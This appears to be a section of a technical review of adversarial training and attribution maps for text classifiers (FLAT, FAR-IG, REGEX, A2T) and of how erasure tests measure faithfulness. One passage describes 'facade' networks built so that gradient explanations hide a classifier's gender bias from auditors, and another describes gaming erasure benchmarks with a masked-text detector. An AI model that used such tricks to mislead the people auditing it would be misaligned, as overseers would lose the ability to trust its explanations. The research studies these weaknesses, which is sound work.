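During training, FLAT randomly masks words. It keeps each word with probability φ, the word's importance, and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. A word with an importance of 0.1 is masked nine times out of ten, so the classifier can't learn to rely on it. After training, FLAT multiplies each embedding by φ instead of masking at random.

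The network minimizes

L_pred + γ × L_imp

L_pred is the classification loss on the masked original and adversarial texts, minus β times the entropy of the masks. The entropy is highest at φ = 0.5, so this term keeps a word's φ near 0.5 unless moving it lowers the classification loss enough. Most words should then end up with φ near 0.5, with a few important ones near 1 and some unimportant ones near 0.

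L_imp is the sum of |φ(word) − φ(substitute)| over all replaced words. If the attack replaces "clever" with "smart", and their importances are 0.9 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.5, and training reduces it by moving the two importances closer together. Without this penalty, the classifier would receive "smart" at less than half strength and might base its prediction on "film" instead.

The penalty works well only if the attack chooses good synonyms. When the attack replaced "treat" with "cure" in a film review, FLAT's LSTM relied on "cure" just as it had relied on "treat" in the original. Chen and Ji count this as a success, but "cure" isn't good evidence of praise in a film review. Because φ is global, "cure" also has the same importance in every other review.

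### What FLAT gained

For the CNN on SST-2 under TextFooler, Kendall's tau between the IG maps of original and altered texts was 0.46 with standard training, 0.52 with adversarial training and 0.70 with FLAT. FLAT beat both baselines in the other 31 combinations of network, dataset and attack as well. Its average lead over each baseline was 0.09, although ten of its leads over adversarial training were 0.03 or less. With LIME, FLAT led both baselines in all 32 combinations, by an average of 0.04 over adversarial training, but tau on the two transformers never exceeded 0.25. FLAT's accuracy on unaltered texts was never more than two points below that of standard training.

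FLAT also keeps more predictions from flipping, which can raise tau by itself because these averages include flipped pairs. This may account for the two most extreme results, both for the CNN. On SST-2 with TextFooler, accuracy under attack was 35 points higher with FLAT than with adversarial training, and tau was 0.18 higher. On AG News with PWWS, the gains were 38 points and 0.35. But flipped predictions don't explain the general improvement, because in the other 30 combinations of model, dataset and attack, larger gains in accuracy didn't go with larger gains in tau (the correlation is about −0.15). For the LSTM on TREC with PWWS, for example, accuracy rose by under 4 points and tau by 0.18.

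The masks might explain much of the stability. With φ fixed, a word's IG score contains φ as a factor, and every unreplaced word has the same φ in both texts. The two maps therefore share part of their ranking whatever the rest of the network does. This overlap is legitimate because the masks limit which words the classifier can use. But the masks alone could make the maps more stable, even without the penalty on synonyms.

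Chen and Ji removed each term in turn, but only for the LSTM on SST-2 under TextFooler, and they reported accuracy rather than tau:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| FLAT | 17.8% |
| FLAT without the synonym penalty (γ = 0) | 10.0% |
| FLAT without the entropy term (β = 0) | 8.2% |
| FLAT with neither | 8.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 12.4% |

Training with only one of the two terms loses the gain. Without the entropy term, all the masks stay close to 1, so the classifier learns nothing about which words matter. Without the penalty, the importances of synonyms differ more.

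But the last two rows should be nearly equal. With all masks near 1 and no penalty, FLAT reduces to ordinary adversarial training, yet its accuracy is 4 points lower. FLAT's lead over adversarial training is 5.4 points, so random variation between runs could account for much of it. The penalty is also tiny in this experiment, where γ = 0.001. It adds less than 0.005 to the loss for a text with five replaced words, while the classification loss is about 0.105 even for a text classified correctly with 90% confidence.

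The CNN results give another reason to suspect large variation. A CNN trained with FLAT on TextFooler examples from SST-2 classified 42.6% of texts correctly under PWWS. Another, trained with FLAT on PWWS examples, classified only 14.8% correctly, even though it had trained on that attack. The second CNN's tau was 0.58, against 0.57 for adversarial training. The first CNN, which had the tau of 0.70, looks like an unusually lucky run, but it's hard to be sure with one run per setting. The consistent direction of the results across 32 combinations is better evidence for FLAT than any of its large gains.

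### How FAR-IG works

FAR-IG attacks the map directly. It adapts a method for image classifiers from Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, short for "framework for attributional robustness". Training alternates between a search for a damaging text and an update of the network. For a text s with attribution map A(s), the search looks for the permitted text s̃ that maximizes

(1 − u) × L(s̃) + u × d[A(s̃), A(s)]

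L is the classification loss and d the distance between the maps, here based on the cosine. The weight u sets how much the search cares about changing the map rather than the prediction. The network then minimizes, at the text s_adv that the search found,

(1 − v) × L(s_adv) + v × d[A(s_adv), A(s)]

With u = v = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training.

For medical abstracts about cancer, Ivankay and colleagues set both weights to 0.85. If the network classifies the altered text correctly with 90% confidence and the cosine between the two maps is 0.64, the classification part of the loss is 0.15 × 0.105 = 0.016 and the attribution part is 0.85 × 0.18 = 0.153. Making the map more stable can then reduce the loss much more than making the network more confident.

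The image version searches by following the gradient, which doesn't work for text, so FAR-IG uses the DARE attack to swap real words. It computes the maps with IG, which itself uses gradients, so each update needs gradients of gradients. This takes a lot of memory, so the batch size was 4 for cancer abstracts, compared with 128 in standard training, and 8 for drug reviews, compared with 64.

The table gives the average cosine similarity between original and attacked maps:

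| Dataset and training | Saliency | DeepLIFT | IG | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, adversarial | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Cancer abstracts, FAR-IG | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, adversarial | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Drug reviews, FAR-IG | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The gain for IG on drug reviews is the most impressive, because ordinary adversarial training had achieved almost nothing there. The ratio r for these maps fell from 2.8 to 0.8, almost entirely because the maps changed less. The gains also extend to the three attribution methods that FAR-IG didn't train on, although saliency had little room to improve.

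There is no FAR-IG result for the long hospital discharge summaries, probably because of memory limits. Ivankay and colleagues call FAR training a bottleneck without large GPUs. A method like FAR-IG would be most useful on this dataset, because ordinary adversarial training didn't improve the cosine for IG there.

Training for stability also reduced classification performance on the cancer abstracts. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels found), was 0.82 with standard training, 0.78 with adversarial training and 0.73 with FAR-IG. Nearly all of the loss was in precision, which fell from 0.78 with standard training to 0.62 with FAR-IG. On drug reviews, FAR-IG and adversarial training both had an F1 score of 0.92.

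The comparison with adversarial training is also not quite fair, because FAR-IG attacked 60% of the texts in each batch and A2T only 30%. Some of the gain may come from training on more altered texts.

### Tested on the attack it trained on

FAR-IG's training used texts altered by DARE. The evaluation also used DARE, with the same settings, so it applied the same kind of change to new texts.

Robustness to one search often doesn't carry over to another, as A2T-trained models showed under TextFooler, and the same could happen with explanation attacks. The extension to saliency, DeepLIFT and attention only partly addresses this, because DARE attacked those maps too with swaps from the same language model. A better test would use TEF, which draws its substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, or XAIFooler, which doesn't change the most important words.

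It isn't clear what the network trained on for drug reviews. Ivankay and colleagues list u as 0, which would mean that the search ignored the map and looked only for texts that raise the classification loss. But they also label this setting AAT, which in the *FAR* paper is a version whose search considers only the map. If u was 0, the network never trained against an explanation attack on drug reviews, and its cosine of 0.86 is much stronger evidence than if, as the label implies, it trained on the attack later used to test it.

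### Steady maps with fragile predictions

There is a mathematical argument that steady explanations should make predictions steadier too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use a bound of this form:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖x′ − x‖ + (κ/2) ‖x′ − x‖²

Here κ is the upper limit on curvature, written as B earlier. If the slope at x has length 2, the step has length 0.5, and κ is 4, the output can change by at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A perfectly stable gradient map has κ = 0, which lowers the maximum change in output to 1.

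Stability removes only the second term. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its saliency map never changes. But if the gradient has length 20 and the score is 1, a shift of 0.05 in the input can bring the score to zero, which makes the prediction very fragile.

The image experiments in *FAR* include cases like this. Ivankay and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits in several ways, then attacked their predictions and their IG maps separately:

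| Training | Accuracy under attack | Kendall's tau under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.1% | 0.10 |
| Adversarial | 92.7% | 0.19 |
| Attribution only (AAT) | 0.0% | 0.72 |
| Attribution and prediction (AdvAAT) | 77.1% | 0.73 |

The network trained only for stable attributions had some of the steadiest maps, but the attack flipped all of its predictions. Even the combined method was less accurate under attack than ordinary adversarial training on all five image datasets. On text, FAR-IG's maps were much steadier than those from adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 0.87 against 0.89 on cancer abstracts and 0.65 against 0.67 on drug reviews.

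The same paper gives another reason for repeated runs. Ivankay and colleagues varied how they drew the digit classifiers' starting weights. Among adversarially trained networks, tau for saliency maps ranged from 0.01 to 0.45, while accuracy under attack stayed between about 89% and 94%.

### Steady maps that mislead

A stable map can also be wrong about the model. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, built classifiers that are misleading on purpose. They trained a small second network, which they call a facade, to give all classes nearly the same score but to have large gradients at words of their choice. Then they added its output g to the output f of a fine-tuned BERT:

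f̃(x) = f(x) + g(x)

Since g hardly distinguishes between the classes, f decides the prediction. But the gradients of the two networks also add up, and g's are much larger, so they dominate the combined gradient. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues also merged the two networks layer by layer into a single transformer the size of BERT-large, which makes the facade hard to spot.

On SST-2, the merged classifier agreed with the original on 99% of predictions. In one version, the facade concentrated its gradients on the first word, which raised the share of sentences in which the gradient map ranked that word highest from 8.3% to 99.5%. When Wang, Tuyls and colleagues also trained BERT to have small gradients of its own, the first word received 91% of the attribution on average. Two maps that each give 91% to the first word have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, however they divide the other 9%. Such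 explanations would be extremely stable by the usual measures but would show almost nothing about why the classifier made its predictions.

They also trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data that encouraged it to rely on gender. In the original model, pronouns such as "he" and "her" received 15% more gradient attribution than the average word. After the model was merged with a facade that emphasizes stop words, these pronouns received 56% less, so an auditor who looked only at gradients would miss the bias.

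Integrated Gradients (IG) was much harder to manipulate. In the biographies, it still gave pronouns 54% more attribution than the average word. On SST-2, it ranked the first word highest in 2.8% of sentences, up from 2.2%. The combined model's IG map is the sum of BERT's map and the facade's, and by completeness the facade's scores must add up to the small change in its output between the baseline and the text. But when BERT's own gradients were small, IG ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences. LIME should be unaffected, since it never uses gradients.

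FAR-IG trains on IG, so this particular trick wouldn't work well against it. But the attribution term in its loss is zero for any map that stays the same, including a useless one that always credits the first word, and no other term in the loss measures whether the map is faithful.

I would be surprised if FAR-IG had learned anything so crude.

If the network had steadied its IG maps by a trick, we would not expect its attention weights to have become steadier too. Faking maps within a single network also seems to reduce accuracy. When Wang, Tuyls and colleagues tried to train a classifier's gradients directly, without a separate facade, its accuracy dropped noticeably. The lower F1 score on cancer abstracts may reflect a similar conflict between the two parts of the loss. But Ivankay and colleagues acknowledge that stability was the only aspect of the maps' faithfulness they tested, so a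 trick remains possible.

### Attribution-guided training in 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods, that a very stable map can still highlight a misleading region. Their method, EGAT, penalizes changes in the map under attack and also pulls the map towards a target. All their experiments use images, with a grayscale copy of the photograph as the target, but text has no similarly ready-made target.

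Even for images, the results are mixed. EGAT greatly improved accuracy under attack. On one set of photographs, for example, it reached 98%, compared with 77% for the best competing method. Removing the highlighted region lowered the confidence of EGAT models more than that of models with standard training on seven of eight datasets, which is the desired result. But when shown only the highlighted region, EGAT models also kept less of their confidence on seven of eight. The main comparison doesn't report how much the maps change under attack.

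Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME as a training signal, again only for images. They flag a feature as spurious if LIME gives it a high score that a reference network doesn't support, if its gradient is very large, or if its LIME score varies a lot between altered copies of the input. Training then masks the flagged features, penalizes their gradients and adds adversarial examples. Accuracy on small photographs under a PGD attack rose from 44% to 71%. However, the tables compare the full method only with a baseline, not with adversarial training alone, so LIME's contribution is unknown.

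Recent work on text mostly tries to control which words receive attribution. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) adds to the loss the average squared attribution of words flagged as spurious. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) masks words in a large language model's input, estimates each word's importance from how the model's answers change, and uses these scores to guide a classifier's training.

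*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) comes closest to FAR-IG. It replaces tokens at random or by an adversarial search, then penalizes the size of the gradients on the altered text. But small gradients can still change direction completely. Unlike FAR-IG, none of these three penalties compares a text's attribution map with that of its altered version.

### Are consistent reasons part of robustness?

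Chen and Ji argue that a robust model should give the same prediction for the same reasons. They illustrate this with a model that correctly labels two versions of a positive review, relying on "clever" in the first and on "cinema" in the second, where it is right by luck. When an attack replaces "dull" with "pesky" in a negative review, the model again relies on "cinema" and gets the label wrong. On this view, unstable attributions suggest that the next attack may succeed.

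The best evidence that consistent attributions make a classifier more robust is FLAT's accuracy against unfamiliar attacks. Chen and Ji took the four SST-2 networks trained on TextFooler examples and tested them on six other attacks. FLAT was more accurate than adversarial training in all 24 cases, though sometimes by less than one point. But FLAT adds masks as well as the synonym penalty, so something other than consistent attributions could explain the improvement. FAR-IG is some evidence against the argument, because it made attribution maps much steadier without improving accuracy under attack.

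A more direct test would take word swaps that leave the prediction unchanged and divide them into those that change the attribution map a lot and those that barely change it. One could then make the same swaps in new texts and count how often the prediction flips. The two groups would need to have similar effects on the classifier's confidence in the original texts, because a swap that nearly flips one prediction is likely to flip others. If the swaps that changed the map a lot still caused more flips, the map would have revealed a weakness that the predictions alone did not.

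## Whether erasure tests show more faithful attributions after adversarial training

A stable attribution map can still misrepresent the classifier, so faithfulness needs its own test. Researchers usually run an erasure test, which removes the highest-scored words and measures how much the prediction changes. If the map correctly identifies the words the classifier relied on, the change should be large.

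Yoo and Qi ran an erasure test on classifiers trained with A2T and concluded that adversarial training improves interpretability. Li and colleagues also reported higher scores for REGEX, which combines virtual adversarial training with a gradient penalty and attention guidance. But Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found no consistent effect in 32 adversarially trained models. They also argue that erasure scores are a poor way to compare classifiers, and most of the other evidence supports them.

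### Four erasure scores

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that "a clever, moving film" is positive, and its attribution map ranks the words "clever", "moving", "film", "a". Masking the words one after another in that order lowers the confidence to 70%, 40%, 35% and then 30%.

AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) averages these drops. Yoo and Qi define it for a single text as

AOPC = [1 / (K + 1)] × Σ (k = 1 to K) [p(full text) − p(text without its top k words)]

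and then take the mean over all texts. With K = 4, the example gives (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.37. Other papers divide by K, which would give 0.46.

Crothers and colleagues define fidelity as one minus the share of words masked by the time the predicted class changes. For example, if the class changes when the second of four words is masked, fidelity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. If the class never changes, fidelity is 0.

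Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence after removing the explanation, which is the map's top-ranked words. If removing the top two words lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.50. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only the explanation, so lower is better. If "clever moving" alone gets a confidence of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05. Researchers often average each score over explanations of several lengths.

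These scores work reasonably well for comparing two maps of the same classifier. If a poor map ranks the words "a", "film", "clever", "moving", and the confidence falls to 0.89, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30 as they are erased, AOPC is only 0.19 and fidelity is 0. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six faithfulness scores by how reliably they favoured relatively faithful explanations over random ones, and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best.

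Testing claims about adversarial training requires a different comparison, which keeps the explanation method the same and changes the classifier. A higher erasure score could then mean that the method describes the new classifier better, or that the new classifier reacts more strongly to missing words.

### LIME explanations after A2T

Yoo and Qi used LIME to explain 1,000 test texts per dataset, with 1,000 altered copies of each text. They then removed up to ten words from each text. The table gives AOPC multiplied by 100. SSMBA and back-translation (translating a text into German and back) are the non-adversarial controls.

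| Training | BERT: IMDB | BERT: MR | BERT: Yelp | RoBERTa: IMDB | RoBERTa: MR | RoBERTa: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| A2T-MLM | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −1.13 |
| SSMBA | 7.21 | 32.21 | 10.94 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| Back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −1.06 |

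A2T scored higher than standard training in all six comparisons. Extra training texts alone don't seem to explain the gains, because both controls lowered BERT's score on every dataset.

But two of the three gains for BERT are under one point. Yoo and Qi trained each model from three random seeds but report only one AOPC value per model, with no measure of spread. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, suggest how large that spread might be. They trained ten BERT models per dataset, differing only in the seed, and scored LIME's comprehensiveness on 500 texts. The 95% margins of error for the average were between 2.8 and 5.7 points on five datasets. All of A2T's gains are within or below that range, and averages over fewer seeds would usually be less certain.

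The comparison is rough because Hase and colleagues used other datasets and removed up to half of each text, which produced higher scores. Their margins were 3% to 12% of their scores. A2T's gains on MR (2.5%) and Yelp (3%) are still too small to distinguish from chance, but its 38% gain on IMDB is less likely to be due to chance. IMDB is also the only one of the three datasets where A2T clearly made BERT more robust to TextFooler.

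Results for A2T-MLM, the other variant of the training, cast doubt on whether robustness caused the gain. Training BERT with A2T-MLM lowered the success rate of the same attack from 37.7% to 24.7% on MR and from 47.1% to 27.9% on Yelp, but AOPC fell on both datasets. On IMDB, AOPC rose even though TextFooler's success rate increased from 85.0% to 88.2%.

The values near zero are also suspicious. RoBERTa classifies 87.5% of MR snippets correctly, but its score of 0.01 implies that deleting the ten most important words from these short texts barely changes its average confidence. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT. That can't explain why BERT's score on MR falls from 33.43 to 0.39 with back-translation while its accuracy stays the same. A mistake in computing some of the scores seems at least as likely. The three RoBERTa comparisons therefore add little evidence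 for A2T.

### REGEX and its ablations

REGEX shifts the embeddings within the same tiny radius as SMART, instead of swapping words. Its attention guidance, or explanation-guided training, masks the 15% of words with the lowest IG scores in each text. It then pulls the attention weights on both the full and the masked text towards the IG map.

Li and colleagues rescale the erasure scores by how much confidence the classifier loses when every word is removed. In the film example, this total loss is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Keeping only the top two words limits the loss to 0.05, so normalized sufficiency is (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.60 = 0.92. Removing those two words causes a loss of 0.50, so normalized comprehensiveness is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Higher is better for both. Li and colleagues average each score over explanations that contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

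On the datasets that the models trained on, REGEX raised the normalized sufficiency of IG in all six cases. But Li and colleagues also scored random maps, and these often improved as well:

| Dataset | IG, standard → REGEX | Random map, standard → REGEX |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.38 → 0.30 |
| IMDB | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| Yelp | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.23 → 0.35 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.34 → 0.50 |
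| Amazon, pantry | 0.27 → 0.52 | 0.25 → 0.55 |
| Amazon, instruments | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.16 → 0.52 |

A random map does not depend on the classifier, so its score can rise only because the classifier changed. On instrument reviews, IG's score rose by 0.41 and the random map's by 0.36. Most of the apparent gain in faithfulness there comes from the REGEX classifier staying confident when it sees only a few words of the review, whichever words they are. On pantry reviews, IG ended up slightly below the random map.

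The film and Yelp reviews are better evidence. On these, IG's lead over the random map grew from between 0.02 and 0.04 to almost 0.2. Its lead in comprehensiveness also grew on SST, IMDB and Yelp, but on instrument reviews both maps' scores fell by 0.10.

These results are for the whole package. To isolate the adversarial part, one needs the ablations, in which Li and colleagues retrained the classifier without some of its components. They did this only on SST:

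| Training on SST | Sufficiency: IG | Sufficiency: random | Comprehensiveness: IG | Comprehensiveness: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Guided | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Guided + gradient penalty | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Guided + virtual adversarial | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Gradient penalty + virtual adversarial | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
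| All three (REGEX) | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Explanation-guided training alone does not improve IG. This is a little surprising, because it exposes the classifier to masked texts much like those in the sufficiency test. The gains come from the two robustness components.

Virtual adversarial training seems to matter more than the gradient penalty. Adding it to guided training doubles IG's comprehensiveness, from 0.20 to 0.40. Adding it when the gradient penalty is already in use raises comprehensiveness from 0.24 to 0.43. The effect on sufficiency seems less consistent, with a fall from 0.42 to 0.40 in the first case and a rise from 0.33 to 0.49 in the second. But IG's lead over the random map grows by 0.13 in both cases. The leads of the other four attribution methods that Li and colleagues tested also grew in both cases, except for one score that stayed level.

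This is probably the best evidence that adversarial training makes attribution maps of text classifiers more faithful, but it comes from one dataset of short texts, and no variant used virtual adversarial training alone. Li and colleagues also warn that the results vary between runs. Without guided training, for instance, the classifier's F1 score was 85.2 with a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 89.7 and 0.05 for the full method.

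The evidence that REGEX made the classifier more robust is also thin. It comes from an attack that expands or contracts phrases and swaps names in 400 IMDB reviews. The attack's success rate fell from 11.7% to 3.2%, but these edits are much milder than TextFooler's.

### Thirty-two adversarially trained models

Crothers and colleagues ran a much broader test, using BERT and RoBERTa models for four tasks: SST-2, tweets about climate change, and two sets of online comments that the models classify as toxic or non-toxic (Wikipedia Toxic Comments and Civil Comments). They retrained each model separately against each of four attacks, with training data that was half original and half adversarial. They explained the predictions with IG and measured fidelity by replacing the top-scored tokens with the token for unknown words.

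The table gives fidelity on unattacked texts, in percent. The last column is the share of texts for which the model, before adversarial training, predicted the same class no matter how many tokens were masked.

| Classifier | Fidelity before | Fidelity after, lowest to highest | Never flipped, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 35% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 | 35.5% |
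| BERT, climate | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 5.5% |
| RoBERTa, climate | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 | 14% |
| BERT, Wikipedia | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 9% |
| RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 | 86% |
| BERT, Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, Civil Comments | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 | 94% |

Crothers and colleagues reasonably conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity across datasets, but fidelity rose consistently on the two toxicity datasets, in all 16 cases and by 44 points on average. On SST-2 and the climate tweets, it rose in 7 cases and fell in 9, always by less than 4 points.

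None of the 32 models had a large fall in faithfulness on ordinary texts. This also counts against the warning in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations in domains other than images.

The large gains in fidelity for toxicity classifiers after adversarial training may not reflect better maps, because fidelity also depends on how many texts flip (last column). A text that never flips scores 0, so BERT's fidelity of 10.3% on Civil Comments comes entirely from the 12% of texts that do flip. Their average fidelity must be about 10.3 / 12, or 86%, which means that on average they flip after losing only about 14% of their tokens. On these texts, the original maps already found words that could change the prediction quickly.

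After training against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, BERT's fidelity on Civil Comments was 80.5%. Since no text can score above 100%, at most 19.5% of the texts can still have predictions that never flip when words are masked, compared with 88% before training. Most of the rise in fidelity therefore reflects a change in how the classifier reacts to masked text.

That change may well be for the worse, because about 91% of the Wikipedia comments are non-toxic, and masking words in a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. One possible explanation is that many adversarial examples in these datasets are toxic comments disguised with misspellings or odd words. Training on them would teach the classifier to treat unfamiliar tokens as a sign of a disguised insult, so a harmless comment with several unknown tokens would look toxic. In sentiment data, attacks can disguise both positive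 and negative reviews, so unfamiliar tokens would not point to either class, which would fit the stable fidelity on SST-2. Checking this explanation would require knowing which way the predictions flipped, which Crothers and colleagues don't report.

Texts that never flip also distort the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments. BERT has the higher overall fidelity, at 30.4% against 11.8%. By the same calculation, however, RoBERTa's average fidelity on the texts that do flip is 84%, and BERT's is only 33%. These two averages cover different texts, so they don't prove that RoBERTa's maps are better, but they do show that overall fidelity is a poor measure of map quality.

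### Classifiers have no training on masked text

A classifier with ordinary training has never seen text with many words masked or deleted. Crothers and colleagues give an example from SST-2, the positive phrase "the beautiful images and solemn words". IG ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking these words in turn lowers the classifier's confidence from about 99% to 72%, but also masking "the" and "and" raises it back to 95%. When every word except "words" is deleted instead, confidence is still 95%. The prediction never flips, so the phrase has a fidelity of 0 even though IG's ranking seems sensible.

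They also compared the internal representations of masked and unmasked texts. In every combination of model and dataset, masking more tokens moved the average representation further from that of the original texts. On SST-2, where the texts averaged about 12 tokens, masking only two important tokens produced representations far from those of the training data.

Hase and colleagues accept that an erasure test is still legitimate for a single trained classifier, because the fall in confidence is a fact about the classifier being explained, but they object to what determines the fall. If someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of individual words and explains a prediction by masking the word, the comparison is always with the classifier's output for a lone mask token. No training example directly influenced that output, so it depends largely on the random seed and on other choices that nobody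 wants an explanation to reflect.

They tested how much this matters by adding randomly masked copies of the training texts, with the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell by 7 to 16 points on the five datasets in their main comparison. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 52.0 to 36.3. A training change unrelated to explanation quality can therefore move an erasure score much more than A2T did. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts attributions as faithful only if the model has trained on the kind of masked text they rely on.

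Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited the same weakness deliberately. They added a detector that recognizes whether a text has had words removed. Complete texts go to the original classifier, but if the explanation words are missing, the combined system returns zero confidence in the original label. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention maps from 0.18 to 0.89, although the explanations and the predictions on complete reviews stayed the same. The score for random maps rose from 0.01 to 0.65.

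The experiment shows that a classifier's behaviour on complete texts barely constrains its erasure score. Nobody suspects that adversarial training adds such a detector, but if it makes a classifier less confident on incomplete texts, comprehensiveness will rise in the same way.

An untrained classifier can score well on an erasure test. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) took trained classifiers and replaced the layers on top of the pretrained encoder with random ones. Using KernelSHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, they measured the share of tokens they had to mask before the prediction changed. For a BERT classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies, this share was 15% with the trained layers and 9% with the random ones. A lower share counts as more faithful on this test, so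 the classifier with random layers scored better.

An explanation can be faithful even if the classifier is useless. But random maps improved too, from 51% to 25%, so the untrained classifier's predictions were simply easier to flip.

### When robustness lowers the score

Masking important words until the prediction changes is also a simple adversarial attack. Crothers and colleagues show a news item about a recall vote on Hugo Chávez that BERT correctly classifies as world news. Replacing "vote" with "election" changes the prediction to business news, and so does masking "vote". The synonym swap counts as a robustness failure, but the masking counts as a success for the explanation because masking a single word changed the prediction.

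Adversarial training is meant to prevent the first result, and if it works it may also prevent the second. The more robust classifier would then have lower fidelity, even with a perfectly accurate saliency map. Texts from successful attacks show the same conflict. On SST-2, the original BERT had a fidelity of 87.9% on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool it, compared with 49.1% on ordinary texts. Its wrong predictions depended on a few substituted words, so masking those words quickly reversed the predictions.

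Whether this is unfair depends on the task. Deleting "clever" and "moving" from a short review removes the evidence that it was positive, so we would expect the classifier to lose confidence. Deleting a few words from a polite comment gives no reason to call it toxic, so a good classifier's prediction shouldn't change.

Redundancy can lower the score even where a reaction would be reasonable. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two small models that each have four inputs, all present. One needs either input of each pair:

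0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removing inputs from two models with the same weights. The "or" model needs only one input from each pair, while the "and" model needs both. The highest comprehensiveness that any attribution method could reach was 0.6 for the "or" model and 0.925 for the "and" model. Yet the "or" model is more robust, because it can lose one input from each pair without its output changing.

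Adversarial training could also push scores the other way, by making a classifier rely on fewer words. Edin and colleagues compare two linear models whose exact attributions are known:

| Model | Exact attributions | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Concentrated | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

When two attribution maps are both perfectly faithful, the model with the more concentrated attribution can still score better on erasure tests. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, adversarial training concentrated attribution on fewer features inside a language model. If the same happens with words, AOPC would rise after adversarial training even if the maps were no more faithful than before.

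Real classifiers differ just as much. Edin and colleagues searched every order of removal for short Yelp reviews and found that the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The two models also differed in training data, but Edin and colleagues expect the limits to vary even between models that differ only in their random seed. They suspect that scores based on flipped predictions, such as fidelity, have similar problems.

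They list REGEX among the studies whose conclusions this calls into question. REGEX's normalization doesn't help with the two linear models, because both go from an output of 1 with all inputs to 0 with none. Comparing each map with a random one doesn't help either. Removing the inputs in random order gives an average score of 0.625 for both models, so the exact maps do better than random by 0.125 for the spread-out model and by 0.275 for the concentrated one.

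IG's growing lead over random maps in the REGEX ablations could therefore mean that virtual adversarial training made IG more faithful, or that it made the classifier depend on fewer words. Telling these apart would require comparing each map with the best and worst possible maps for the same classifier.

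## How to compare the explanations of two differently trained classifiers fairly

A fair comparison needs classifiers that differ only in adversarial training and tests whose scores can be compared between classifiers. In most published comparisons, the models also differed in other ways. Sinha and colleagues had no standard BERT to compare with their adversarially trained one, and the models in the DARE paper differed in batch size and training time. Even when the training is otherwise matched, a plain erasure score partly measures how a classifier reacts to incomplete text.

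### Training the classifiers

Each step in the training prevents a particular mistake:

1. Start all the classifiers from the same pretrained weights, with the same architecture, batch size, learning rate and number of updates. Otherwise the encoder or longer training could explain a difference in the maps.
2. Train an extra group on the same number of additional texts, altered without any attack. This separates the effect of adversarial examples from the effect of more data.
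3. Train several classifiers of each kind with different random seeds. A single pair could differ by luck.
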